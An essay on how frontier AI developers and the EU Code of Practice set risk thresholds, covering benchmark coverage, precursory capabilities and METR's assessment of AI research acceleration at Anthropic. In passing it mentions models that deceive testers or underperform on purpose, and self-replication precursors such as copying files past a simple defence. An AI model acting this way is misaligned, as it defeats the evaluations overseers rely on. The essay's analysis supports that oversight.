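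The Code requires developers to use capabilities to define the levels of risk at which they will act. They may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A threshold based only on what people have already done with a model would fit this requirement poorly. The Code also calls for developers to elicit capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers. It therefore treats latent capability as the main concern and makes developers responsible for eliciting it.

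*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether public benchmarks could supply the evidence the Code requires. The researchers collected about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks and used a language model to match them to the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. More than half of the matched questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate. None tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

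This is good evidence that a developer could not meet the Code's requirements by running popular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about testing as a whole, because specialised tests exist for some of the missing abilities. For example, RepliBench had covered the components of self-replication four months earlier. The study also used a language model to judge what each question measures, although the researchers checked its reliability. A question about hallucination may test what a model knows as well as its tendency to make things up.

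The researchers did not try to match the questions to affordances. This was reasonable, because exam questions cannot measure how many people use a model or how well a company guards its weights. A regulator has to get that information from the developer.

### Warnings before a threshold

A developer that waited for the full ability to appear would have little time to prepare. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), a paper from Apollo Research, suggests watching for "precursory capabilities", abilities a model would gain on the way to a more dangerous one. The paper groups these capabilities into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about precursory capabilities as soon as internal tests revealed them, and the information would receive more protection as the model neared the line.

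For self-replication, precursors might include the ability to rent a computer or copy a large file past a simple defence. These abilities are much easier to test than the whole task, but the tests have the same limits as other component tests. Precursors are therefore more useful for deciding when to test further than for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

Some developers use early warnings in roughly this way. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", meant to show that a model may reach one of its critical levels before the next full assessment. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, with lighter requirements. In 2024, Anthropic turned its autonomous replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more evaluation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described required its stronger protections. Its current policy suggests it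 may also add earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

### Acting early or waiting for effects

A threshold on ability allows a developer to act before anybody is hurt, but whether a model is judged to have crossed it depends on elicitation, which developers often describe poorly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven of twelve companies' policies covered elicitation. A threshold on effects seems to avoid this problem because it depends only on what has happened, regardless of any hidden ability.

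Anthropic's experience shows that effects can also be hard to establish. METR needed private data and interviews, and its estimate still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. The result depended on which models it counted. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only after METR included unreleased models. Even then, the researchers had to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

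Outsiders could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust the company and its chosen reviewers about effects almost as much as about abilities.

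Thresholds on effects also trigger late, as expected. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had failed to identify one in time before. A company that needs six months of doubled progress to be convinced will have made a year's worth of progress by the time it acts.

How much this delay matters depends on the danger. A biological threshold has to rely on a model's abilities or on how much the model helps people in harmless experiments, because nobody should wait for a pandemic to confirm that it can help start one. The effects of faster AI research build up over months, so a company may still be able to respond after noticing them.

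Google DeepMind gives another reason to use observed effects for AI research. It does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so its own progress is a fair guide to what its models can achieve. In most other fields, someone else might put far more effort than the testers into drawing out a model's abilities. Google's reasoning addresses this elicitation problem well as long as the company uses its models fully, but less well for a model that underperforms on purpose or has only just finished training.

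Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording is a compromise that let the company declare the threshold met before the observed rate had clearly doubled. Google DeepMind's wording requires an acceleration that has already happened, though a smaller one could be enough. Anthropic's wording lets the company forecast an effect instead of measuring it, but forecasting is also difficult, and METR could not publish the forecasts for future models. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require risk assessments before training or internal deployment begins. Such assessments would have to rely on forecasts and on the abilities of earlier models, because a model that doesn't exist yet has had no effects to measure.

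A developer could use both kinds of threshold and act on whichever it reaches first. An early sign of ability would trigger moderate precautions, and an observed effect would trigger stronger ones even if the ability tests had found nothing. This would reduce the harm from missed abilities but cause more false alarms. The approach would work better if developers recorded their forecasts with an outside reviewer before each new model. The reviewer could then compare the forecasts with what happened and publish how often each developer had been wrong, without revealing how it trains its models.
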